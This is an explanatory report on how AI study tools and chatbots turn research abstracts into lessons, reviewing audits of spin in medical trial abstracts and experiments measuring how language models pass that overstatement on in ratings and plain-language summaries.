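# AI lessons made from research abstracts and the amplification of spin

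## How an abstract becomes a lesson, and where error can enter

An abstract is the short summary at the start of a research paper, usually 150 to 300 words long. It gives the study's purpose, methods, main results and conclusion, and it is often the only part people can read without paying. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn an abstract into a study guide, a quiz, a short video, or a podcast in which two synthetic voices discuss the findings. The resulting lesson is usually longer than the abstract, and its audience usually knows less about the field than the abstract's readers do.

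Abstracts often make results look more favourable than they are, which researchers call spin whether or not it is intentional. An AI model that turns such an abstract into a lesson may repeat the overstatement or strengthen it, and it may invent details that the abstract leaves out. Someone who studies a fluent, well-organised lesson may also become more confident in the finding than the evidence justifies.

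### The tools and what goes into them

Google's Gemini Notebook, called NotebookLM until July 2026, generates study material from documents that users supply. Woodward (2026), in *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook*, reported that it had reached more than 30 million people and over 600,000 organisations. Google's *Create a notebook in NotebookLM* lists outputs that include study guides, briefing documents, flashcards, quizzes, slide decks, and audio and video overviews. The program sometimes makes one automatically when a user first adds a source. According to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, the default audio format is a "Deep Dive", in which two hosts discuss the material at length, while a "Brief" has one speaker and lasts under two minutes.

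These products have moved into ordinary schooling. Google (2026) announced in April that students could make their own notebooks in Google Classroom, its software for running school classes, with up to 50 documents in each. The University of Virginia offers the tool to staff and students at no extra cost and suggests using it for study guides and review material (*Notebook LM (Google)*). TestingCatalog's *Gemini Notebook adds Voice Chats and Interactive Reports* (2026) lists spoken conversations, new quizzes and short educational videos among the September additions. General chatbots can do much the same if a user pastes in text and asks for a lesson, and their makers now build study features too. In October 2026, OpenAI introduced flashcards and quizzes for users under 18 (*Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*).

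Some video tools start from the whole paper. Cristobal, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTok*, describe a system to which a researcher uploads a paper. A language model analyses the text, picks out key findings and drafts a script, and a second model generates the pictures. The researcher can revise both, so an expert on the study sees the script before the public does. The finished video runs for 45 seconds, according to the University of Washington, where the team works. Two commercial services that Cristobal and colleagues used for comparison, SciSpace and PDFtoBrainrot, also take the full PDF but give the user no say while the video is in the making. (PDFtoBrainrot sets its narration to footage of video games.)

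Other video companies need only part of the paper. invideo tells users to paste in the paper's text "or just the abstract and conclusion". In Medeo's *Research Paper to Video*, the first step is to paste the abstract and main findings. A lesson made this way can look exactly like one made from the full methods and results.

Gemini Notebook can make a lesson from a complete paper or from its abstract alone. Google's *Add or discover new sources for your notebook* gives a limit of 500,000 words per source, so a complete paper fits easily, and the program also accepts short pasted text. When a source is very short, the program cites the whole document instead of individual passages, but Google doesn't say how short the source must be. If a 250-word abstract is short enough, users lose the easiest way to trace a sentence in the lesson back to a sentence in the source, even though the model has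 to add the most material when the source is this short.

### Why the abstract is often the whole source

Nobody appears to have counted how many AI-made lessons rely on an abstract alone, but there is indirect evidence that many do. Gemini Notebook does not support paywalled web pages, and it imports only the text of an ordinary web page, not the pages it links to. A student who links to an article's entry in PubMed, the main index of medical research, would therefore import little more than the abstract.

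Research tools that find papers for the user run into the same barrier:

- Scopus AI, which the publisher Elsevier offers to subscribing universities, writes its summaries from abstracts by design, as *Scopus AI-Enabled Features (Scopus AI, Semantic Search, AI Query Builder)* explains.
- Elicit, a tool that searches papers and extracts data from them, marks a paper "Abstract only" when it has not retrieved the rest. An undated email from Elicit put the share of papers used in full at 40% of those in an average report, up from 30%.
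- Consensus, a similar service, typically has full text only for open-access papers, according to SMU Libraries in Singapore.
- The connector in Anthropic's *PubMed* gives the chatbot Claude abstracts, and full text where a free archive holds it. Another, in Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*, supplies "snippets" of articles from the publisher Wiley.

These services mostly write research summaries, but a teacher can ask a chatbot to turn one into a lesson. The label marking a source as abstract-only may be lost along the way.

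Access can make a large difference to what an AI agent finds. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to find 102 known articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. The agents found 42 and 15 of the articles without a university library login, and 82 and 79 with one. Paywalls were not the only obstacle. One agent at first found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society because the society's website blocked automated requests, even though its journals become free after a year. The test is only indirect evidence about lessons, since it covers one topic in meteorology and measures whether agents find articles. But an agent that cannot open an article can, at best, work from its abstract.

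There are also technical reasons to work from abstracts. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark for paper-finding agents, limits its search to titles and abstracts because the usual retrieval programs handle long documents poorly. It acknowledges that abstracts often omit critical details. When an agent opens a paper's "full text", it receives at most 12,000 characters each time, about 41% of the body of a typical paper.

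People relied on abstracts before AI systems did. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians were 2.4 times more likely to read an abstract than a full article.

### How to read a trial result

Much of the research on spin concerns randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment. Four terms are enough to follow it.

The primary outcome is the result that investigators designed the trial to measure and that readers should mainly use to judge it. Investigators are supposed to name it in advance so that they can't choose whichever outcome happens to look best afterwards. If two treatments have identical effects and a team compares them on 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one comparison looks "significant" at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

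A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event, such as the worsening of a cancer, happens in two groups. A ratio of 1 means the rates are the same. A ratio of 0.92 means that patients whose cancer has not yet worsened go on to have it worsen at 92% of the rate in the comparison group.

Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of patients. The 95% confidence interval around it is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data; over many trials, intervals calculated this way contain the true value 95% of the time. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments had the same effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below .05. A large p-value does not mean that the treatments are probably equal, because a small trial can produce one even when the treatments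 differ a good deal.

### A trial that could not settle the question

Yun and colleagues reprint an abstract that shows the problem well. It describes a 2002 trial that randomly assigned 400 postmenopausal women to one of two drugs. All had advanced breast cancer that had progressed despite earlier hormone treatment. Researchers replaced the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" so that readers' opinions of the drugs wouldn't affect how they read the abstract.

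The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio was 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and a p-value of .43. The best estimate is that the rate of progression was 8% lower on A, but the data are also compatible with a rate 26% lower or 14% higher. The authors concluded that A was "at least as effective" as B, with efficacy results "slightly favoring" A.

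"At least as effective" means that A is not worse, and a non-significant difference cannot show that. A non-inferiority trial can support such a claim. Before seeing any data, the investigators fix a margin, which is the largest disadvantage they would accept in exchange for, say, fewer side effects. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. The upper limit here is 1.14, so A would count as non-inferior with a margin set at a hazard ratio of 1.25, but not with one set at 1.10. Investigators who choose the margin after seeing the results can therefore pick one that gives the conclusion they want. The abstract doesn't report a margin.

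The conclusion has some basis. The interval makes a large disadvantage for A unlikely, and a doctor might reasonably treat A as one more option. But "at least as effective" is a different and much more exciting message than "the trial found no clear difference, and A could be somewhat better or somewhat worse".

Other figures in the abstract can give the reader the same impression. The median time to progression was 5.4 months on A and 3.4 months on B, a gap that looks substantial even though the groups hardly differed over the whole follow-up. Each median marks only the time by which half of a group had progressed, whereas the hazard ratio uses the whole follow-up. Among patients who responded, tumours stayed smaller for a median of 19.0 months on A and 10.8 months on B, but only 17.5% of patients in each group responded, so these medians describe about 70 people. An analysis of all patients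 did find a significant advantage for A on this measure (a ratio of 1.35, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.67), but it was a secondary outcome.

Researchers in an earlier project had rewritten the abstract to remove the spin. Their version leaves out the two median response times, adds that 35.4% of patients on A and 33.5% on B had died by the time of the analysis, and concludes that A "was not more effective" than B. That wording is better but still a little too firm, because the trial failed to show that A was more effective but did not rule it out.

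### What a lesson can do to the claim

The following passage is an invented example, not a model's output. A student who asks a model for a simple lesson from the original abstract might get similar text.

> Endocrine treatments slow some breast cancers by blocking the hormones that help them grow. This trial enrolled 400 women whose cancer had worsened despite such treatment. Treatment A was at least as effective as comparator B. Treatment A keeps advanced breast cancer in check for longer. Only 3% of the women stopped taking it because of side effects.

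"At least as effective" is propagation, because the lesson overstates the study exactly as much as the abstract did. The next sentence, about keeping cancer in check for longer, is amplification, because it makes a stronger and broader claim than the abstract. The abstract used the words "slightly favoring" and limited its conclusion to postmenopausal women whose disease had progressed on the drug tamoxifen. The lesson drops both this restriction and "slightly", which is a hedge, a word that limits how strong or broad a claim is. It also turns the past-tense result of a single trial into a generic, an unquantified present-tense statement about a whole category.

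The 3% figure for women who stopped treatment is a fabrication. The abstract contains no such figure, only the remark that both drugs "were well tolerated". A reader can discover this by comparing the lesson with the abstract, but would need the full paper to find out whether the number happens to be right. The opening sentence about hormones is not in the abstract either, but it is an elaboration, a true addition that helps a beginner. Good teaching depends on elaboration, so a check that penalised every addition would penalise good lessons.

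Long formats need much more text than an abstract provides. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-minute podcast takes 1,500 words, six times the length of a 250-word abstract. Repetition can fill some of that gap, but the model has to supply the rest. In *From Academic Text to Talk-Show*, Yeo, Moorhouse and Wan (2025) thought NotebookLM's podcasts promising for second-language learners but warned that the hosts tend to "extract, embellish and augment" the content, with a risk of misrepresenting the original. They based this judgement on examining the tool as teachers and did not report an error rate.

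The example also shows the difference between faithfulness and factuality, which product descriptions tend to conflate. A generated text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is right, and factual if it agrees with the world, whether or not the source contains the point. "At least as effective" is faithful to the abstract but goes beyond what the trial established, while the sentence about hormones is factual but absent from the source. Google's *6 ways to use NotebookLM to master any subject* describes flashcards and quizzes as "grounded entirely in your sources", which is a promise of faithfulness. Google acknowledged the limits of such a promise in *NotebookLM now lets you listen to a conversation about your sources*, which called the podcasts "simply a reflection of the sources that you've uploaded". A quiz made from the breast-cancer abstract could be perfectly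 faithful to it and still mark a student wrong for answering that the trial left the question open.

### Three gaps to measure separately

Between the trial and the student's belief about it, there are three places where the claim can drift from the evidence.

The gap from study to abstract is the difference between what the investigators found and what they wrote in their summary, and it arises before any AI is involved. Auditors measure it by comparing the abstract with the full report, especially on the primary outcome, and they often find spin when that outcome was not significant. A model that receives only the abstract may be unable to detect the spin. In the breast-cancer case it can, because the abstract gives the hazard ratio and its interval. If an abstract omits an unfavourable primary outcome, even a very able model cannot recover it from that text.

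Any difference between the claims in the abstract and those in the lesson comes from the model. Researchers can measure these differences by having human experts or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) compare the two texts claim by claim. They can also give a model two versions of one abstract, with and without spin, and compare what it writes. Yun and colleagues did this with 22 models and found that spin carried over into simplified summaries, but wrote that it "remains unclear" whether models amplify it.

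The gap from lesson to reader is the difference between the text and what someone believes after studying it. The useful measure here is calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence in a set of claims matches the share that are true. A student who is 90% sure of each of ten statements is overconfident if only six are true. An accurate lesson can still make a student overconfident if its tone is more certain than its content, and a sceptical student can discount the claims in an exaggerated lesson.

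The three gaps are a way of organising the evidence, and no study found so far has measured them all on one scale. Audits count abstracts, comparisons of texts count claims, and reader experiments use ratings of benefit or confidence, so the results cannot simply be added up. The gaps can also offset one another. Suppose a model correctly interprets the interval from 0.74 to 1.14 and writes that the trial did not show which drug was better. Its lesson is closer to the study than the abstract is, but a test that scores lessons only by agreement with the abstract would count that sentence as an error.

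## Audits of abstracts: how often they overstate the study

The gap between a study and its abstract is the easiest of the three to measure. Most audits cover medical trials, where the primary outcome gives auditors a fixed standard for judging the abstract.

### How an audit works

Auditors search a medical database for randomised trials from a set period or group of journals. They usually keep only trials with a clearly stated primary outcome that did not reach statistical significance (null trials). Two raters then read each paper independently and record on a standard form whether the title, the abstract and each section of the main text contain spin, and of what kind. The raters discuss their disagreements, and a third person resolves any that remain.

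Auditors choose null trials because overstatement is easiest to recognise there. If the main comparison showed no significant difference but the abstract still recommends the treatment, the abstract overstates the result. When the result is significant, raters have to judge whether the benefit is as large or as useful as the abstract suggests, which is much harder to do consistently.

The method comes from Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They examined 616 trial reports from December 2006 and found 72 eligible ones with a non-significant primary outcome. They counted as spin anything that highlighted a treatment's benefit despite that outcome or distracted readers from it. The conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) contained spin.

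*"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) found spin in the abstracts of 49 of the 72 reports (68%) and in the main text of 44 (61%). Since spin was nearly as common in the main text, giving a model the full text helps mainly because it supplies the data. The authors' interpretation of those data may be no more cautious there than in the abstract.

### The forms that spin takes

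*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin and sorted the practices it found into four groups.

One form of spin is selective reporting, in which authors pass over an unfavourable outcome and stress a favourable one, such as a secondary outcome or a result in a subgroup of patients in whom the treatment seemed to work. They may also report that treated patients improved significantly during the trial, without adding that the comparison group improved about as much. Among 43 wound-care trials that Chiu and colleagues describe, authors reported at least one non-significant outcome in the main text of 32 papers, but in the abstract of only 12.

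Authors can also make claims that the study's design doesn't support, such as the claim of equivalence in the breast-cancer abstract. In studies without random assignment, the usual fault is causal language. People who choose a treatment may differ in many ways from people who don't, so a better outcome among them doesn't show that the treatment caused it. Yet 53% of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies used wording such as "X increases Y", or a tone that implied a similarly strong result.

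Extrapolation means drawing a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, typically advice for doctors. Of the observational studies in one sample, 56% recommended a clinical practice, and 86% of those did so without calling for a randomised trial first.

The last group covers presentation that makes the data look stronger than they are, such as calling a non-significant difference a "trend". Chiu and colleagues quote a study of a test that diagnoses a fungal infection from traces of the fungus in fluid from the lungs. One passage says that the test "appears to be a useful method" and calls for additional studies. The abstract's conclusion drops both cautions and presents it as "an objective test", so the hedging is lost before any language model processes the text.

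### What later audits found

Khan, Lateef and colleagues (2019), in *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, applied the method to six leading journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 229 trials they found from 2015 to 2017 with a clear primary outcome, 93 had null results. The abstracts of 53 of those 93 trials contained spin (57%, 95% confidence interval 47% to 67%).

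They also graded the severity of spin in the conclusions. Only five abstracts reached the highest level, at which authors don't acknowledge the null result, express no uncertainty and don't call for further trials. Thirty were at the lowest level, where some acknowledgement or caution remains. Severe spin was much more common in the 2006 trials, where *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, 2013) reports that 33% of abstracts had high-level spin in their conclusions. Audits that find similar overall rates of spin can therefore differ widely in how severe it is.

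*Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate in another specialty. Of 66 null trials published between 2010 and 2023, 35 (53%) had spin in the title or abstract. The most common strategy was to emphasise a significant secondary outcome (31 of 84 instances of spin). Only two instances were claims of equivalence. Khan and colleagues also found few such claims, in nine of 93 abstract conclusions, but several older audits in Chiu and colleagues' review found them to be the most common form of spin.

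Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, found spin in 25 of 71 trials (35%) in myeloma, a blood cancer. They included trials regardless of their results and rated whole reports, some of which were conference abstracts. Among the 22 null trials, the rate was 64%, close to what Boutron and colleagues had found 16 years earlier.

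Readers can't easily tell from a study's funding whether its abstract contains spin. When Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports covering 1,110 studies, industry-funded research was about as likely to have spin as other research (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). In myeloma, spin was more common in trials with only non-profit funding (8 of 12) than in those with full or partial industry funding (14 of 54), probably because fewer of the non-profit trials succeeded. When Singstock and colleagues adjusted for several characteristics together, only the result on the primary outcome still predicted spin.

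### Why the rate depends on the denominator

These audits show that more than half of abstracts for null trials contain spin, but they don't show this for medical abstracts in general. The difference is easy to see in the myeloma data because the auditors also rated successful trials.

| Audit | Trials rated | Text rated | With spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutron and colleagues | 72 null | Abstract | 49 (68%) |
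| Khan and colleagues | 93 null | Abstract | 53 (57%) |
| Hamdan and colleagues | 66 null | Title and abstract | 35 (53%) |
| Singstock and colleagues | 22 null | Whole report | 14 (64%) |
| | 46 significant | Whole report | 9 (20%) |
| | 3 not assessable | Whole report | 2 (67%) |
| | All 71 | Whole report | 25 (35%) |

The overall rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the trials. For myeloma, this is (22/71 × 64%) + (46/71 × 20%) + (3/71 × 67%), or about 35%. The overall rate is well below 64% because most of the trials succeeded, and the rate among successful trials was lower.

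The same reasoning sets bounds on the cardiovascular figure. Khan and colleagues found spin in 53 null trials and did not rate the 136 trials with significant results. The rate for all 229 trials could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if none of the 136 had spin, to 83%, if all of them did. It would be about 35% if the 136 had spin at the 20% rate found in successful myeloma trials, but this is only an illustration, since that rate comes from another disease and from whole reports.

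Chiu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they compared earlier audits. The median share of abstracts with spin was 60.5% across five measurements in null trials. It was 16.3% in trials not selected for a null result, though that figure comes from only two measurements.

The median rate of spin in abstracts of observational studies was 31%, based on three measurements. Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, used a language model to rate 663 abstracts from three psychiatry journals, regardless of their results. The model marked 45% as having possible or probable spin, but "possible" is a lower bar than the human audits used. Spin seems to affect a majority of abstracts of trials with null results and a substantial minority of medical abstracts in general, though the second claim is much less certain.

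### How much depends on the raters

Two careful people can disagree about whether an abstract contains spin. Auditors report their agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Khan and colleagues obtained 0.73 for abstract conclusions and 0.64 for abstract results, and Hamdan and colleagues obtained 0.67 overall. These values are reasonably good, but different raters could still change the rates by several points. Khan and colleagues also give two counts of abstract conclusions with spin in the same paper, 45 when they classify the strategies and 41 when they grade severity.

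The choice of checklist matters more. In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) counted an abstract as having spin if it met any of seven criteria. One was failing to mention adverse events, which 90% of the 160 abstracts did. An abstract would meet this criterion even if it didn't mention side effects because there were none. When a paper named no primary outcome, the raters treated every outcome as primary, so a short abstract could hardly avoid omitting one. The authors concede they were "perhaps overly stringent".

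The adverse-events rule was not the only criterion behind the 97%. Raters also judged that 77% of the abstracts presented non-significant primary outcomes too enthusiastically, mostly by relying on improvement within the treated group. That rate is high on its own, but kappa for this criterion was only 0.35. The two raters agreed on 92.5% of abstracts when judging whether negative results were omitted, yet kappa was 0.10. Nearly every abstract fell into the same category on that criterion, so the raters would have agreed about 92% of the time by chance.

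Other auditors adapt the definition to the kind of study. A pilot trial, for example, tests whether a larger trial would be practical, so claims about effectiveness are premature. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* counts any emphasis on effectiveness over feasibility as spin, and finds it in 88% of 147 trials in hip and knee replacement. That rule is sensible for pilot trials, but it makes the result incomparable with the 57% in cardiology. Tier and colleagues cite earlier audits with rates from 3% to 98%, and some of that spread must come from differences in how auditors define spin.

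Raters' expectations could also influence the results, since a rater who expects spin in an industry trial may be more likely to find it. Chiu and colleagues looked at how researchers had assessed spin in 34 reports on the subject, and only two of those reports hid the authors, funding source or journal from the raters.

Spin audits are designed to detect errors that favor the treatment, so they would miss an abstract that turns an inconclusive result into a claim that a treatment does not work. A lesson made from such an abstract would also misstate the evidence. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) looked for this mistake and related ones in the abstract conclusions of null trials and found that poor interpretation was common.

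Counting abstracts with spin also doesn't measure how many readers the spin misleads. That requires experiments on readers. Some spin is little more than tone. Singstock and colleagues judged that 63 of the 71 myeloma conclusions agreed with the primary result, so at least 17 of the 25 reports with spin reached a conclusion that matched it. A specialist might ignore the word "encouraging" in such a report, but a beginner, or a model writing for beginners, might not.

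### Beyond medical trials

Most fields have no equivalent of a primary outcome, so auditors need another standard. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, compared each abstract with the rest of the paper. The papers came from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI: *Agronomy*, *Electronics*, *Fractal and Fractional*, *Healthcare*, *Molecules*, *Sustainability*, a humanities journal and a social sciences journal.

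Thelwall gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, a language model from OpenAI, and prompted it to name the main result. The model then rated how strongly the author claimed that result in the abstract, in the discussion and in the conclusions, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). Thelwall kept only the articles with scores for all three sections, about 14,000 in all, ranging from 193 in the humanities to 2,955 in *Healthcare*.

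In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. It was strongest in the abstract for some journals, including *Healthcare* and *Molecules*, and in the conclusions for others. In the humanities and social sciences, the three sections scored about the same. The pattern fits the usual structure of a scientific paper, where the discussion covers limitations and rival explanations that the abstract has no space for. A model that reads only the abstract would miss many of those qualifications.

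No person checked the scores. Thelwall argues that this was unnecessary because the question was how strong a claim looks to a language model, and the model is what would pass the claim on to users. That is a fair defence up to a point, but the model rated all three sections in response to one prompt, with the whole paper and its headings in view. It may have given discussions lower scores partly because discussions are usually cautious, regardless of how each one was worded. The set-up also differs from the situation that prompted the study, in which a model has only the abstract. Rating each passage separately, without headings and in random order, would be a better test.

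Thelwall measured differences between sections and did not check any claim against the data. A strong claim isn't necessarily an overstatement. If the evidence is good, a firm abstract may be more accurate than an overly cautious discussion. The study makes it plausible that abstracts outside medicine sound too certain, but it gives no rate of spin to compare with those from the trial audits.

Abstracts can also affect models that work from full papers. According to *Less is More* (2026), datasets for scientific summarisation commonly treat the authors' own abstract as the "gold" reference, meaning the correct summary of the paper. A system trained on these pairs of papers and abstracts could learn to overstate findings as well as condense them.

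### The rise of promotional language

Word counts can cover far more papers than human raters can. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, searched 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health for 139 promotional adjectives. They took the adjectives from grant applications, keeping those that two investigators often judged removable without losing information. Between 1985 and 2020, 133 of the 139 became more frequent. "Novel" rose by 524 uses per million words, about a ninefold increase.

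Halvorson, Wong and Feeley (2024), in *Increasing Use of Promotional Language in Orthopaedic Surgery Abstracts*, found that the share of abstracts with at least one promotional adjective grew from 67% in 1985 to 92.5% in 2020. Longer abstracts could explain part of that growth, because they have more room for such words. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, avoided this problem by counting terms per word. They applied the same list to 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024 and found an increase in all 23 fields they examined, with a marked acceleration from 2023.

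Promotional abstracts attract more citations, according to *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, so authors may have something to gain from this style. For spin, however, Khan and colleagues found that cardiovascular papers with more of it in the abstract had slightly fewer citations per year.

Counting promotional words is a poor way to tell whether an abstract overstates its results. The list includes "effective", so the spun conclusion of the breast-cancer trial ("at least as effective") and the corrected one ("was not more effective") each contain one promotional word. It also includes "significant", which in medical abstracts usually refers to statistical significance, as Millar and colleagues acknowledge. There is also no good evidence that spin has increased along with the use of these words. It was more frequent in later publications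 on myeloma, but Perlis found it becoming less common in psychiatry.

The acceleration since 2023 may mean that language models are already making abstracts more promotional. Cunningham and colleagues scored recent abstracts on their use of 300 words that are overused in AI-written text. In the four fields they compared, the quarter of papers with the highest scores used about 30% more promotional terms than the quarter with the lowest. Some of this association is built into the method, because the two word lists share words such as "groundbreaking". Authors who like promotional language may also be keener to use AI. If models do add some of the promotional language, a lesson made from a recent abstract may have gone through a model twice, first when the authors polished the abstract and again when a student asked for an explanation.

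## Paired-abstract experiments: how models respond to spin

More than half of null trials have abstracts with spin, so people must often give such abstracts to language models. The main evidence on how the models respond comes from the paired experiment by Yun and colleagues.

### Thirty trials with two abstracts each

The abstracts came from an earlier experiment on how spin affects cancer specialists. For that experiment, researchers picked 30 abstracts of randomised cancer trials, each comparing two groups and including at least 100 patients. None of the trials found a significant difference on any primary outcome, but all the abstracts overstated the treatment's benefit. The researchers wrote a neutral version of each, within 25 words of the original length, and masked the treatments' names, as in the breast-cancer abstract.

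Yun and colleagues gave these 60 abstracts to 22 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. Seven were commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other 15 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and seven of those had extra training on biomedical text.

Each model had three tasks. In the detection task, the model received a definition of spin and judged whether the abstract contained any. In the rating task, it scored how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely), and the prompt didn't mention spin. In the last task, it summarised the abstract in language a fifth grader (about ten years old) could understand.

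The main measure for the rating task is the benefit gap, which is the average rating for the spun abstracts minus the average for the neutral ones. A positive gap means the model rated the treatment higher, on average, when the abstract contained spin.

### Recognising spin and resisting it

On average, the models classified 67% of the abstracts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 97%, followed by GPT-4o Mini with 85%. Some models gave the same answer for every abstract and scored 50%. Extra medical training didn't help, since the biomedical models averaged 63% and the general open-weight models 64%.

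The benefit gap averaged 3.38 points across the 22 models and ranged from 1.24 to 6.05. Every model had a larger gap than the human experts who had answered the same question in the earlier experiment, whose gap was 0.71.

Models that were good at detecting spin were still susceptible to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassified only about two of the 60 abstracts, but its benefit gap was 2.50. GPT-4o Mini had a gap of 3.57, slightly above the average. A model may therefore identify spin when asked about it and still rate the treatment much more favourably because of it when asked something else. Requests for a lesson usually fall into the second case, because they seldom ask the model to check the study for spin.

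Better prompts can improve detection. Perlis gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories. The model was right in 95.8% of its judgements on 60 abstracts from the same earlier experiment, and all its errors were false alarms.

Some kinds of spin are hard to detect from an abstract alone. In outcome switching, for example, authors replace the planned primary outcome with another or change the outcomes' order of importance, and a reader has to know the original plan to notice. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, tested small open-weight models on one part of this problem, deciding whether a reported outcome matches a trial's primary outcome. Three models voting together were right for 90% of 2,496 pairs, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right for 79%.

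### What a four-point gap means

The benefit gap is harder to interpret than it looks. Yun and colleagues describe a trial that added "intervention A" to colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, to find precancerous changes. The spun abstract reports true-positive rates of 14.4% with the addition and 11.4% without it among women with mildly abnormal smear tests, and concludes that the combination gives "a clinically meaningful increase" in detection for these women. The neutral abstract reports rates of 21.8% and 19.9% for the two whole groups (p = .143) and concludes that the combination "was not more effective". GPT-4o Mini gave the treatment a 7 based on the spun abstract and a 3 based on the neutral one.

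Spin added four points only if 3 is the right score. If a fair reading of the trial deserves a 5, the model's score was two points too high for the spun version and two points too low for the neutral one. This second possibility is realistic, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about 1.5 percentage points in favour of colposcopy alone to about 5 in favour of the combination. As in the breast-cancer trial, "was not more effective" is firmer than the interval justifies, and a model that takes the phrase literally will score the treatment too low. The average gap of 3.38 is ambiguous in the same way, because no one established a correct rating for any of the trials.

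The two versions also differ in content as well as tone. In the passages that Yun and colleagues reprint, the spun abstract gives results for subgroups, while the neutral one gives the overall result. Someone who sees only the spun abstract has more reason to expect a benefit, so even an ideal reader might rate the benefit somewhat higher. The experiment measures the combined effect of omission, emphasis and wording, which is the effect a real abstract would have, but it doesn't show how much of the gap in ratings is due to poor judgement by the model.

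A small gap isn't always a sign of good judgement. A reader who gave every treatment a 5 would have no gap. BioMedGPT 7B, which had the smallest gap, was among the models that sometimes failed to return a valid rating. The human experts' small gap is probably better evidence of scepticism, because they also rated the spun trials 0.59 points less rigorous than the neutral ones. Some may have noticed that the conclusions didn't fit the results.

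### Why the summaries show propagation

To test whether plain-language summaries preserve spin, Yun and colleagues had three of the models read the summaries from all 22 and answer the same question about the treatment's benefit. These judges rated the benefit higher when a summary came from a spun abstract than when it came from a neutral one, and the gaps were almost the same as when they had rated the abstracts themselves.

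| LLM judge | Gap when rating abstracts | Gap when rating summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 3.59 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 4.40 | 4.32 |

The spun abstracts made treatment A look better, and it still looked better after the models rewrote them for children. Which model wrote the summary made little difference. This is good evidence that models pass on the spin in the abstracts they summarize.

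The rating gaps did not grow after simplification, so they are not evidence that it amplified the spin. But equal gaps don't rule amplification out. If a judge rates two abstracts 7 and 3 and their summaries 8 and 4, the gap is four points both times, even though both summaries make the treatment look better than their abstracts do. A rating of benefit could also miss some kinds of amplification, such as extending a result to patients the trial did not study. Yun and colleagues did not compare the texts claim by claim, so the question remains open.

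The published examples show how varied the summaries can be. When OpenBioLLM 70B summarised the spun abstract of a brain tumour trial, it wrote that treatment A did not improve independence or survival but did lower the risk of the tumours returning. Its summary of the neutral abstract mentioned the same advantage but concluded that A was no better than observation "for most outcomes". Both summaries report the disappointing main result and differ mostly in what they put last. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B did worse with a leukaemia trial. From the spun abstract, it wrote that the medicine "didn't really change how long the kids lived" and, a few sentences later, that using it "was a good thing for survival", so a child could reasonably come away with either message.

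No lay readers rated any of these summaries, so the effect on the intended audience is unknown. The judges are a poor substitute because they are susceptible to spin themselves, and OpenBioLLM's gap on the summaries was almost twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

The summaries were also much shorter than most lessons. They averaged 208 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 150 words, and the researchers capped them at 300. A model that shortens an abstract can drop a caveat, but it has little room to add claims. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to spin when a model has to expand an abstract, as it would for a podcast.

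### Prompts that reduce the gap

Yun and colleagues tried three prompts intended to make the ratings less sensitive to spin. Each one defined spin and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts that contain it.

When the prompt included a correct label for whether the abstract contained spin, the average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.94. This is impractical as a remedy because someone has to identify the spin beforehand. When the prompt instead included the model's own earlier verdict, which was often wrong, the gap fell only to 2.59. The gap fell most, to 1.14, when the model was told to decide whether the abstract contained spin and then rate the treatment in the same response. This helped all 22 models, including those that were poor at detecting spin.

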